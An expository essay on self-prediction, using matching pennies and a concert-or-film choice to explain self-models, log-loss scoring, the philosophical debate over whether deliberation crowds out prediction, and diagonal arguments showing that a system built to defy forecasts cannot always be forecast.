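# Predicting one's own choices: the self-model as forecaster and as opponent

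## What it means to predict one's own next move

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of what it will do. Anyone who plans makes such forecasts. For example, a person who pays for a year at the gym expects that she will still be going months later. Philosophers ask whether a person can forecast a choice that she still regards as open. Logicians and computer scientists ask whether a program can work out its own output before producing it, and game theorists ask what happens when an opponent makes the forecast too.

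The simple game of matching pennies shows most of the difficulties. Two players each hide a penny, heads or tails up, and uncover them together. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the pennies match and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. Suppose the first player, Nora, tries to write down before each round what she will play. She has noticed over a long evening that she favours heads, so she writes "heads", but then she plays tails. She may still know herself well. If her choices work like a lottery that yields heads seven times in ten, "heads" was the best guess anyone could have made, and the same guess will be wrong in about three rounds out of ten.

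An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues write it as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions, where a history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. Nora's policy may be to play heads with probability 0.7 regardless of history, or it may depend on who won the last round. Her self-model is whatever she uses to forecast her own play, such as a tally, a hunch or a careful simulation. It may be wrong or incomplete. A self-prediction is the forecast she gets from her self-model, usually a probability distribution.

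The idealised learning agent that Catt and colleagues describe has a self-model made of many candidate policies, each with a weight. The agent observes its own actions, and Bayes' rule raises the weight of the candidates that gave those actions a high probability. Nora could do this on paper, starting with equal weights on two candidates, one that plays heads half the time and one that plays heads with probability 0.7. Her forecast of heads is then 0.6. If she plays heads, the weight on the 0.7 candidate rises to 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583, and her next forecast of heads rises to about 0.617. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) go further by using one model to predict both their observations and their own actions, so they learn about themselves in the same way as they learn about everything else.

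### What the forecast is about

A player who asks "What will I play?" may be trying to predict either the move itself or its probability. One round shows whether a prediction of "heads" was right. A probability such as "heads, 70%" has to be tested over many rounds, because a single tails is consistent with it.

Another question is what Nora would play if circumstances differed, for example if she had lost ten rounds in a row, when she has never lost more than four. Her policy covers that case even though it has never come up, so a tally of her past rounds may predict tonight's play very well but be no help in answering this question.

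Such hypothetical moves can matter to a choice in the actual situation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, gives a card game as an example. A player receives a high or a low card at random and may show it. Her opponent then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, he will state zero and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, an opponent who reasons well about her will take any hidden card to be high, so she will lose a whole dollar when she holds a high card, and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, he can do no better than *p* = 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she holds. To judge her move with the low card, she therefore needs to forecast her own move with the high one.

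### Before, during and after the decision

The time of the forecast also matters. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz considers an agent who forecasts at time t0 a choice she will make at a later time t1. At t0 she is in much the same position as an observer, drawing a conclusion from evidence about her habits. At t1 she is deliberating, but she still has that evidence and may well remember her earlier estimate and how she reached it. Philosophers disagree about whether she can still hold an option-credence then, which is a probability for an act she is still deciding whether to do.

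Once a person has decided what to do, she can also use her intention to predict what she will do. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a player who expects to lose a match. She may predict the loss because her opponent is better, or she may decide to throw the match because she sees some advantage in losing. Evidence bears on whether she will lose, the question she considers in predicting, while the reasons for and against losing bear on whether to lose, the question she considers in deciding.

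A forecast made after the decision can still fail, because people change their minds or their hands slip. This is unlikely in matching pennies, where the gap between deciding and acting lasts a second or so, but more likely with the gym membership, where it lasts a year.

If Nora decides by chance, how well she can predict her move also depends on whether she has seen the result. Suppose she rolls a ten-sided die under the table and plays heads on one to seven. Before the roll, she can know only that she has a 70% chance of playing heads. Once she has looked at the die, she can predict her move with near certainty, while her opponent knows no more than before.

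### Why an agent may not know its own next move

The die makes the choice nondeterministic, meaning that the same agent in the same situation can act differently by chance. Game theorists call this randomness private when an opponent can neither see nor reproduce the draws. Chance can also enter an agent's choices by accident. Demski and Garrabrant mention a cosmic ray that damages a machine's circuits and sends it right when it almost always goes left. They also discuss learning programs that occasionally try each available action at random to find out what it leads to, and they note that this works only if the program cannot tell when it is about to act at random.

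Chance in the surroundings can have the same effect on a forecast. Suppose Nora plays heads with probability 0.9 after a win and 0.5 after a loss, and her opponent picks heads or tails with equal probability, so she wins half her rounds. Someone who must forecast her play before the previous round has finished should give heads a probability of 0.7, the average of the two. An observer who sees only her pennies, and not who won, could not tell her from a player who plays heads with probability 0.7 in every round.

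She may also not know her own policy. Many people believe they play evenly when they don't, and they can learn this from a record of their play.

An agent may also be unable to predict its move because it lacks the time to compute it. Suppose Nora resolves to play heads if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of the square root of two is even. The rule involves no chance and she knows it completely, but she cannot say what she will play until someone has calculated the digit. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Standard probability theory excludes it by assigning probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that reasoned that way and knew its own program would already know its action. Better memory would not bring real agents up to this standard. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," as Demski and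 Garrabrant put it, since a self-model accurate in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent.

### Scoring a self-prediction

These obstacles damage a forecast by different amounts, which can be measured with a scoring rule such as log loss, a common choice. On each round the forecaster loses −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the probability she gave to the act that then occurred. If she gives each of two acts a probability of 0.5, she loses one bit whichever occurs. Her loss is zero if she was certain of the act that occurred and infinite if she was certain of the other.

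Log loss rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Log loss is strictly proper, and a line of algebra shows why. Write *p*(*a*) for the policy's probability of act *a* and *q*(*a*) for the self-model's. Then

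expected loss = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *q*(*a*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ [*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)].

The sum −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. It does not depend on the self-model, so better self-knowledge cannot lower it. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the self-model from the policy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree.

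For a Nora who plays heads with probability 0.7 on every round, the figures in bits come out as follows.

| Self-model's probability of heads | Entropy of the policy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.222 | 1.103 |
| 1.0 | 0.881 | infinite | infinite |

Even a perfect self-model has an average log loss of 0.881 bits a round and gets some moves wrong. A forecaster who cannot see the die must guess independently of how it lands. Always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, always guessing tails is right 30% of the time, and any mixture falls in between. If Nora guesses heads in seven rounds out of ten, to match her own frequencies, she is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So before the die lands, no one, including Nora, can expect to be right more than 70% of the time.

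Hit rates also distinguish self-models poorly. Forecasts that put heads at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 all score 70% because they all predict heads, though their log losses are very different. Even with log loss, it can take many rounds to tell self-models apart. The correct self-model gains an average of only 0.119 bits a round over one that puts heads at 0.5. Over ten rounds, that typically shifts the odds between them by a factor of a little more than two, which is weak evidence. Over a hundred rounds, the factor is typically in the thousands.

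How bad an error is depends partly on the scoring rule. If the correct forecast is 0.7, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are both off by 0.2, but under log loss the overconfident 0.9 adds nearly twice as much expected loss as the underconfident 0.5. Under squared error, both have an expected loss of 0.25, of which 0.21 is unavoidable. The correct forecast has the lowest expected loss under both rules. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) gives the general result that, with any proper scoring rule, expected loss splits into an irreducible part and a part due to the forecaster's error.

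However, the irreducible part of the loss depends on what the forecaster can observe, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes clear. If Nora plays heads with probability 0.9 after a win and 0.5 after a loss, a forecaster who does not know how the last round went loses at least 0.881 bits on average. One who does know faces an entropy of 0.469 bits after wins and 1 bit after losses, so the minimum average loss falls to about 0.735 bits. The hit rate stays at 70%, because knowing the last result never gives a reason to guess tails. A forecaster who can see the die loses nothing.

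With the square root of two, the entropy is zero from the start because the rule has only one possible output. If Nora puts heads at 0.5, the whole bit she loses is therefore divergence. Ordinary ignorance of one's habits also counts as divergence, but Nora can reduce this loss only by doing the calculation, not by consulting a longer record of her past play.

### When the opponent forecasts too

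In matching pennies, Nora's opponent can profit from a forecast that is wrong three times in ten. If he knows that she plays heads with probability 0.7, he can play tails every round without seeing the die, win 70% of the rounds and gain 40 cents a round on average.

Game theorists call a choice made at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy, and a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the others do a best response. Constant tails is his best response to Nora's mixed strategy of playing heads with probability 0.7. Her best response to constant tails is constant tails, and his best response to that is constant heads. She then does best with constant heads, which leads him back to constant tails. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same cycle to show that two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly.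 If the first plays heads and the second foresees it, the second plays tails, but the first, foreseeing that, would have played tails as well.

The circle stops only when both players choose heads with probability 0.5. Against an opponent who does this, every strategy earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing. This is the only Nash equilibrium in matching pennies, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Each player's policy also has the highest entropy possible with two actions, one bit. At equilibrium, Nora can know her policy exactly and still predict her next move correctly only half the time.

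A best response takes the opponent's strategy as given. When the opponent's move depends on a prediction of hers, Nora also needs a view about how her act bears on his. Causal decision theory, in the version that Fallenstein and colleagues use, evaluates an act by the consequences it causes. Evidential decision theory, as Meulemans and colleagues describe it, selects the act that an agent would most like to learn she had performed. Suppose Nora's opponent predicts her well and has already placed his penny. A causal reasoner treats that penny as fixed, estimates which side is up and tries to match it. An evidential reasoner treats her playing heads as evidence that he foresaw it and put down tails. The two theories can also recommend different acts to a player who faces an exact copy of herself.

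## Whether an agent can assign a probability to a choice it is still making

Nora is deciding whether to go to a concert or a film tonight. A friend who knows her tastes thinks there is a 70% chance she will choose the concert, and last week she would have said the same. People who think she can't assign that probability while she is still deciding often quote the philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

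### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the slogan can express. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. If Nora were certain that she would go to the concert, she would have nothing left to decide. According to the strong thesis, an agent assigns her options no probabilities at all, not even intermediate ones such as 0.7. Many philosophers have accepted some version of the weak thesis. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

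Neither thesis rules out conditional probabilities. Nora may think that her probability of getting home after midnight is 0.9 if she goes to the concert and 0.2 if she goes to the film. But if the strong thesis is right, she can have no overall probability of getting home after midnight. If she put it at 0.55, we could solve 0.55 = 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of going to the concert, and find that *p* is 0.5. So an agent who has no probability for her act also has none for anything she thinks depends on it.

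Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis false. One of his objections, which he admits is a quibble, is that Nora can be certain that she will go to one or the other. More seriously, he argues that probability 0 does not always mean impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, yet a sequence that never converges remains possible. Similarly, a person choosing a point on a line might give every single point probability 0 without ruling any of them out. Levi therefore requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes excludes it.

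Even this version can be disputed. Nora may be certain that she won't go to the opera only because she knows she won't consider it, yet believe that she might go if she considered it. Rabinowicz grants Levi the weak thesis for the sake of argument and concentrates on the strong one.

Levi applies both theses only to the choice an agent is making now. He thinks an agent can forecast her own later choices just as she forecasts other people's. Spohn once considered extending the strong thesis to later choices, but he eventually allowed probabilities for those.

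### The argument from betting

Suppose Nora is choosing between a concert worth $10 to her and a film worth $8. A friend offers her a bet that pays $5 if she goes to the film. If she buys the bet for *C* dollars and sees the film, she ends up with 13 − *C* dollars, which is more than the concert's $10 whenever *C* is below 3. So she will buy the bet at any price below $3 and then go to the film. Dividing $3 by the $5 payout gives 0.6, which on the usual reading of bets would be her probability of seeing the film. But this figure depends only on what the concert, the film and the bet are worth to her, and she may have thought the film very unlikely before her friend offered the bet.

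The figure also changes with the stake. Nora needs a net gain of more than $2 to prefer the film, so the most she will pay is always $2 less than the stake.

| Stake | Price limit | Price limit divided by stake |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2 | 0.5 |
| $5 | $3 | 0.6 |
| $10 | $8 | 0.8 |
| $20 | $18 | 0.9 |

If these ratios measured how likely she thought she was to see the film, they would all be the same. She would also gladly take the other side of the bet. If she sells the $5 bet for $2 and goes to the concert, she ends up with $12, and if she buys it for $2 and sees the film, she ends up with $11, both more than $10. For someone with a proper betting rate, the most she would pay for a bet is also the least she would accept for it.

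The argument for the strong thesis, which goes back to Spohn, uses four premises:

1. A person's probability for a statement is her betting rate for it, meaning the price divided by the stake in a bet of which she would take either side.
2. Her betting rate does not depend on the size of the stake, or on whether anyone has actually offered her a bet.
3. If the statement is that she will now do a certain act, buying the bet makes that act more valuable to her.
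4. She will do whatever brings her most, and she knows that she will.

Given the last two premises, the price she will pay for a bet depends on the payoffs, as in the table. She therefore has no betting rate of the kind the second premise describes, and so, by the first premise, no probability for her choice.

Rabinowicz begins with the assumption that Nora knows she will do what brings her the most. She needs this confidence to buy the bet, because if she might still go to the concert after buying it, she would be risking $2.90 to gain ten cents. But if she is certain of her rationality and can work out which act is best, she is already certain that she will go to the concert before anyone offers her a bet. That contradicts the weak thesis, so a defender of both theses can't use the assumption.

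A more cautious version assumes only that Nora thinks she will probably do what brings her most. The offer then raises her probability of seeing the film, so her response to it can't reveal the probability she had before. Rabinowicz objects that this would rule out far too much. A bet on what she will choose next month would give her a new motive next month, so by the same reasoning she could have no probability for that choice. A defender might imagine a bet that she forgets as soon as she makes it, so that it wouldn't affect her later motives, but this would not work for a choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget.

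In the end Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but he rejects the premise that probabilities are betting rates. This is a reasonable objection, because a quantity can exist even if measuring it changes it. For example, a warm thermometer gives a false reading for a small drop of water because it heats the drop, but the drop still had a temperature beforehand.

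Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure an option-credence without changing it. Suppose Nora assigns a probability of 0.3 to choosing the film. Her friend names a price for the $5 bet, and she must accept or refuse before he says whether she will buy or sell. At $2, she would lose 50 cents on average by buying and gain 50 cents by selling. If she has no idea which he will require and judges the offer by its worse outcome, she will refuse. At $1.50, the average gain is zero either way, so she can accept, and that price is 0.3 of the $5 stake, which matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party wants. Under a different rule for choosing under uncertainty, such as Levi's own, she would refuse even at $1.50.

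Levi's version of the argument treats the bet and the act as one choice. Suppose the $5 bet pays if Nora goes to the concert. Buying it for *C* and going to the concert gives her 15 − *C*, which is at least as good as any other combination for every price up to $5. If her betting rate is her probability, she must be certain of going to the concert. Levi's weak thesis then implies that the film is no longer an option. The same would happen in every decision, so nobody would ever have an inferior option to reject, and principles of rational choice would have no use. Levi therefore concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their options.

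According to Rabinowicz, Nora's willingness to buy the bet and go to the concert together does not show that she would buy the bet by itself. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but who had better not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that such doubts do not arise in his example, because Nora can choose buying the bet and going to the concert as a single option, and she is sure that she will carry it out if she chooses it. In his view, someone who considers the bet separately from the act is not deliberating about the act.

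Levi's reply works for the example as he sets it up, but Nora accepts the price there as part of a plan she can carry out, which gives little reason to read it as a degree of belief. Levi himself says that his argument depends on equating such prices with degrees of belief, and that assigning probabilities to one's options is not incoherent in itself. He allows that an agent could have these probabilities while deliberating, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon". The more important question is then whether they are useless.

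### Whether option-credences are idle

Spohn's simpler argument, which Rabinowicz quotes, is that the decision maker picks the act he likes most, however probable or improbable it is. An expected-value calculation supports this. Suppose Nora thinks that if she goes to the concert, she has an 80% chance of hearing a good performance, worth $12 to her, and a 20% chance of hearing a bad one, worth $2. Going is then worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = $10. The calculation doesn't include the probability that she will go, and it shouldn't, because "I will probably go, so I should go" is poor reasoning.

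Rabinowicz replies that a useless probability may still be harmless. Starting to deliberate gives Nora no reason to doubt last week's 70%, so she can keep it. The figure may even save her time, because she need not think long about an option that looks unattractive and that she is very unlikely to choose. Her probabilities may also shift as her leanings change, and in some problems these shifts change how good the options are. Spohn answers that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate.

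Spohn may be right about decision theory, but Nora can use a probability for her choice in other ways. If a babysitter asks at six o'clock how likely Nora is to be late, Nora can give a sensible estimate even though she hasn't decided. She would have no basis for that estimate without a probability for the concert. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the strong thesis and suggests many theoretical roles for option-credences. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote one of his examples, in which a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he has none for her worrying.

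Hájek also argues that such gaps damage the foundations of probability theory. The probability of *B* given *A* is usually defined as *P*(*A* and *B*)/*P*(*A*), which is undefined if the agent has no *P*(*A*). One solution is to take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by a ratio. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, list Hájek himself among the philosophers who have favoured this on other grounds. Evidential decision theory values an act by the probabilities of its consequences given the act, so the gaps harm it less than they seem to. Rabinowicz makes the same point, though he notes that Richard Jeffrey's original version of the theory does require probabilities for the acts.

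Hájek also objects that the strong thesis conflicts with how Bayesians learn. A Bayesian changes her probabilities in response to evidence, but on the strong thesis Nora's 70% disappears when she starts to deliberate and a new figure appears when she stops. Liu and Price reply with the example of a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it through. It would now be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. Any reasoner who takes time to think will have gaps like this. The comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence and Nora may have none. Liu and Price acknowledge this and look for a further reason why deliberation should suspend a forecast.

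The strong thesis could cause more trouble in game theory. Robert Aumann's argument for a solution called correlated equilibrium starts from a shared prior over every combination of the players' moves. In matching pennies, such a prior might give each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. Nora would then assign a probability of one half to her own playing heads, since she does so in two of the four combinations, and the strong thesis rules this out. Levi objects to Aumann's argument for this reason. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether Aumann's results would hold without the shared prior, and he concedes that the strong thesis might have serious consequences here.

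The common assumption that each player knows all the players are rational, including herself, conflicts even with the weak thesis. If Nora knows which moves are rational and that she will make one of them, she knows she won't make any other. Rabinowicz, following Frederic Schick, suggests the weaker assumption that each player believes the *others* are rational, believes that they believe the same of the others, and so on. This seems to be enough for games in which everyone moves once, because a player can work out her best move without assuming she will make it.

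### The argument from freedom

Some philosophers deny option-credences because they think assigning a probability to an act conflicts with regarding it as free. To deliberate, Nora has to treat the choice as up to her. If she consults her record and concludes that she will probably go to the concert, she seems to treat going as something that will happen to her, like rain. Rabinowicz traces the contrast to Kant, who held that we can view an action either as a natural event or from the standpoint of freedom. But Kant also wrote that a man whose conduct we could predict as reliably as an eclipse might still be free.

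Hájek asks why Nora's forecast should be any more disrespectful of her freedom than a bookmaker's. Hers may also be better informed, since she has access to her own inclinations and to everything the bookmaker knows. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that Hájek parodies the argument from freedom and does not answer its best version. She borrows an example of two runners from Berislav Marušić. One has kept only 30% of his past exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to train for a marathon. The other is fit and willing, but must win a place through a lottery with a 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners should regard their odds differently, because the first can control whether he gives up, while the second can't control the lottery. The first runner would be mistaken to treat his 30% as mere luck, and that mistake may cause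 him to fail.

As the comparison shows, the same number can call for different responses, but the first runner still has the number and can use it. Knowing that he tends to give up, he can find a training partner. Vavova makes the same point about smokers, who do better if they know how hard quitting is before they choose how to do it. She therefore claims only that deliberation complicates prediction, which is weaker than the strong thesis. However, the first runner's task lasts for months, so much of his uncertainty is about what he will do later. Nora's choice is over in a minute, and the worry about freedom has less force in her case. She can believe both that she is 70% likely to choose the concert and that the choice is up to her, because the figure doesn't imply otherwise.

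### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, reverses the argument from freedom. In passages that Liu and Price quote, he maintains that an agent needs beliefs about her own acts to see herself as free. If Nora regards going to the concert as under her control, she must be sure that deciding to go will lead to her going. All her evidence about whether she will go then comes through evidence about what she will decide. Joyce adds that, in the right conditions, her beliefs about her decision are self-fulfilling.

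He takes this idea from David Velleman. Suppose Nora would decide on the concert if she believed she would, and against it if she believed the opposite. Adopting either belief gives her evidence that it is true. She can therefore switch between them without learning anything new about the world, which in most matters would be wishful thinking. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. This conclusion depends on the beliefs being self-fulfilling, because an agent bent on defying her own forecasts, like the one in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), would make her beliefs false by holding them.

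Deliberation, on this account, is a process in which Nora's confidence that she will choose an act follows how good the act looks. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses a model by Brian Skyrms to make the idea precise. In one version, she revises her probabilities in rounds by the rule

new *P*(*A*) = old *P*(*A*) × *U*(*A*) / *Ū*,

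where *U*(*A*) is the expected utility of act *A*, a positive number, and *Ū* is the average utility of her options weighted by their current probabilities. With the concert at 10, the film at 8 and even odds to begin with, *Ū* is 9. The probability of the concert rises to 0.556 after one round, 0.610 after two and 0.90 after ten. If her habits had put the concert at only 0.1, it would still pass one half in the tenth round. Evidence from her past affects how long she takes to settle on the concert, but not where she ends up.

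According to Joyce, while an agent is deliberating, the probabilities she assigns to her own acts are predictions of what she will do. Once her deliberation settles, they show how strongly she is motivated towards each act, and if several acts remain, they are no longer straightforward predictions. Joyce uses these probabilities to explain how a decision comes about, but he agrees with Spohn that they should not help to justify it.

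Self-fulfilment may not be enough for Joyce's argument. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up, but this is no reason to ignore evidence, before the toss, that the coin is biased. Similarly, Nora's final belief may be justified whichever way she decides, but her record is still evidence about which belief she will end up with, so Joyce needs a further reason why she may set it aside while she chooses.

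### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about how to use "belief", "intention" and "prediction". They start from Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined a person's degrees of belief by the gambles she would choose. In Ramsey's system, a gamble on whether Nora will choose the concert just adds a prize to the concert, so it can't measure a belief about that choice, and the strong thesis holds almost by definition. Ramsey also distinguished discovering whether something is true from deciding about "something it is within our power to make true or false".

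The claim that no agent can assign probabilities to its options while choosing among them fails for some systems we could build. Suppose Nora carries a phone that uses her bookings and purchases to keep updating a probability for everything she might do. If we count the phone as part of the agent, the agent has credences about its options while Nora is choosing. Otherwise, the phone is just another observer. Liu and Price conclude that a claim about all agents means little until we specify what counts as an agent and what counts as a credence.

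Ramsey and Levi hold that beliefs should fit the evidence. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that an intention is instead something the action should fit. If Nora believes the hall is open and it is shut, her belief is mistaken, but if she intends to go and stays at home, her intention was not a mistake about the world. Joyce, following Velleman, counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. So when Joyce says Nora is "predicting" her act, Levi can agree that something in her mind is getting stronger and call it an intention. When Levi denies that she can predict her act, he means that she cannot forecast it from evidence, and Joyce agrees that she need not base her belief on such a forecast while she chooses.

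This diagnosis fits Joyce better than Rabinowicz. Rabinowicz is defending last week's 70%, which Nora did base on evidence, and he thinks it can guide her attention as she deliberates. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price allow that she may keep such a figure as a record, and they find whether to call it a credence less interesting than what it can do for her. They and Rabinowicz still disagree about its role, since a figure that helps her judge which options deserve her time is more than a record of what she thought last week.

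The part of the thesis that Liu and Price still defend comes from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks Nora whether she believes it is raining, she considers whether it is raining, rather than examining her own mind for signs of the belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the weather. In the same way, when someone asks what she is going to do this evening, she normally answers by considering what to do. She comes to know her act by deciding on it, which no observer can do. Liu and Price argue that while she is doing this, she has set aside the observer's method of forecasting from evidence.

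They consider this more than a limit on attention. They borrow Moran's view that an agent is whatever takes responsibility for its beliefs and choices. Nora's phone may forecast her act well, but it doesn't take responsibility for the act, so its forecast can't answer the question she is facing. This is why "I usually go to concerts" is no substitute for a decision. But this doesn't rule out her also having an estimate based on her record. Transparency concerns how she makes up her mind, and someone who makes up her mind that way may still know how often she has made the same choice before.

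### Coffee at the counter

A man has ordered coffee on 95 of the last 100 mornings. If he walks up and orders it without considering anything else, he is not deliberating, and even Levi would let him forecast his order. If instead he stops to read the menu and wonders about tea, the barista can still assign coffee a probability of 95%. According to the strong thesis, though, the man himself has no probability for ordering coffee until he has decided. If he thinks coffee keeps him awake, it follows that he also has no probability for lying awake that night.

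In a similar case from Liu and Price, a guest-house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and then whether he expects to order it today. The second question sounds odd because, in that setting, it amounts to asking the first one again. If the barista asks the man what he will have, "coffee, with probability 0.95" is not an order. But if a friend at a table asks whether to fetch milk for him, "probably" is a good answer, and his record supports it.

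He can also improve on the barista's figure, because his deliberating is itself evidence. Suppose he stopped to think on only ten of the hundred mornings, and all five of his teas came on those days. Once he notices that he is thinking it over, he should put coffee at about 50%. If that rate holds, the average log loss on mornings when he deliberates will be one bit for a forecast of 50% and about 2.2 bits for a forecast of 95%. So he can make better or worse forecasts while deliberating, which supports Rabinowicz and Hájek. But Spohn and Levi are right that the 50% figure doesn't help him choose his drink.

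### Leaving it to a coin

Suppose that the concert and the film are each worth $9 to Nora, and she decides to toss a coin. If she is bound to follow it, she should assign the film a probability of 0.5 while the coin is in the air. This does not conflict with the strong thesis, because she has already chosen to follow the coin and no longer controls which of the two she will do.

Her bets support this. Suppose a bet pays $5 if she sees the film. If she must obey the coin, the bet adds $2.50 to the average value of her evening, so she will pay up to $2.50. The ratio of price to payout is 0.5, which matches her real expectation of seeing the film. If she is still choosing freely, she will pay up to $5, since she can buy the bet and then see the film, and she would pay just as much for a bet on the concert. Rabinowicz argues that by Levi's reasoning both acts should then have probability 1, which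 is absurd. Levi answers that when options are equally good, only a bet that she will choose one of the best ones has a fixed rate of 1.

Most people who toss a coin to make a choice can still ignore the result. If Nora has bought the film bet for $2.50 and the coin comes up for the concert, the film is worth $14 to her and the concert $9. She has good reason to break her resolution, and if she foresees this she will pay more than $2.50 for the bet. Her forecast of 0.5 therefore depends on her confidence that she will follow the coin toss.

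Liu and Price use two imaginary machines to ask whether the act of choosing might prevent a forecast of the choice. One machine tosses a coin inside itself while its processor keeps working, so it can assign each outcome a probability of 50% during the toss. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that, and it can't expect anything until the processor is back in place. If choosing took up all of a person's attention, people would resemble the second machine, and their inability to forecast a choice while making it would be an accident of how they are built. Nora resembles the first machine while her coin is in the air. Whether she resembles the second when she decides without a coin is a question for psychology.

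## Why an agent that can act against a forecast cannot always be forecast

Nora can use her record to forecast a choice while she is still making it, but she can also let the forecast influence the choice. Suppose she is choosing between a concert and a film, and resolves to do the opposite of whatever anyone tells her she will do. If her friend says "concert", she will go to the film, and vice versa. Even if he knows everything about her, including her resolution, neither answer will be correct.

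A diagonal argument extends this to every possible forecaster by building, for any given one, a system that does the opposite of whatever that forecaster announces about it.

### Building a system that defies its forecast

Suppose someone has written a program *f* that forecasts what any system will do. We give it a description of the system and of the input the system will receive, and after a while it prints "heads" or "tails". We can then build a second program, *g*, that *f* gets wrong:

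1. *g* receives a description of some system *x*.
2. It runs *f* to forecast what *x* would do on receiving its own description.
3. It does the opposite of what *f* prints.
4. We give *g* a description of *g*.

In the last step, *g* receives its own description and runs *f* to forecast what *g* will do with that input. It then plays tails if *f* prints "heads" and heads if *f* prints "tails". In symbols, *g*(*x*) = not *f*(*x*, *x*), so *g*(*g*) = not *f*(*g*, *g*), whereas a correct forecast requires *g*(*g*) = *f*(*g*, *g*). The forecast fails even though both programs are deterministic and *f* has a complete description of *g*. If *f* sometimes runs forever without printing anything, *g* may run forever too, but then *f* has produced no forecast.

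The name "diagonal" comes from a table like the one *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) uses to present the argument. Each row below gives one system's behaviour, and each column gives the description the system receives.

| System | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads | tails | tails |
| B | heads | heads | tails |
| C | tails | heads | tails |
| *g* | tails | tails | heads |

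The bottom row reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each system receives its own description. So *g* differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third. If we add a column for *g*'s own description, no forecaster can correctly fill in the entry where *g* receives it, because that entry would have to be the opposite of itself.

*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a much simpler program that has the same effect on a human forecaster. It prompts the user to predict its output by typing "true" or "false" and then prints the other word, so even a user who has read every line of the program cannot type the right answer.

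### Three conditions that cannot all hold

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do. One of its subjects, Bob, refrains from an act if he hears that its probability is 50% or more, and does it if he hears that the probability is lower. The machine is as accurate about Bob as about anyone else, provided he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask it what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

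Askell identifies three assumptions behind the puzzle:

1. Prediction: some process *f* accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
2. Rebellion: some process *g*, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. Co-implementation: someone succeeds in running *g* on the predictions that *f* makes about it.

Prediction, Rebellion and Co-implementation can't all be true, but any two of them can. If we give up Prediction, the rebel receives its forecast and defies it, so *f* is wrong about that agent but may be right about every other. If we give up Rebellion, an agent can consult an accurate *f* and do what *f* predicts. If we give up Co-implementation, *f* may be right about every system that anyone runs, because nobody ever connects it to a rebel.

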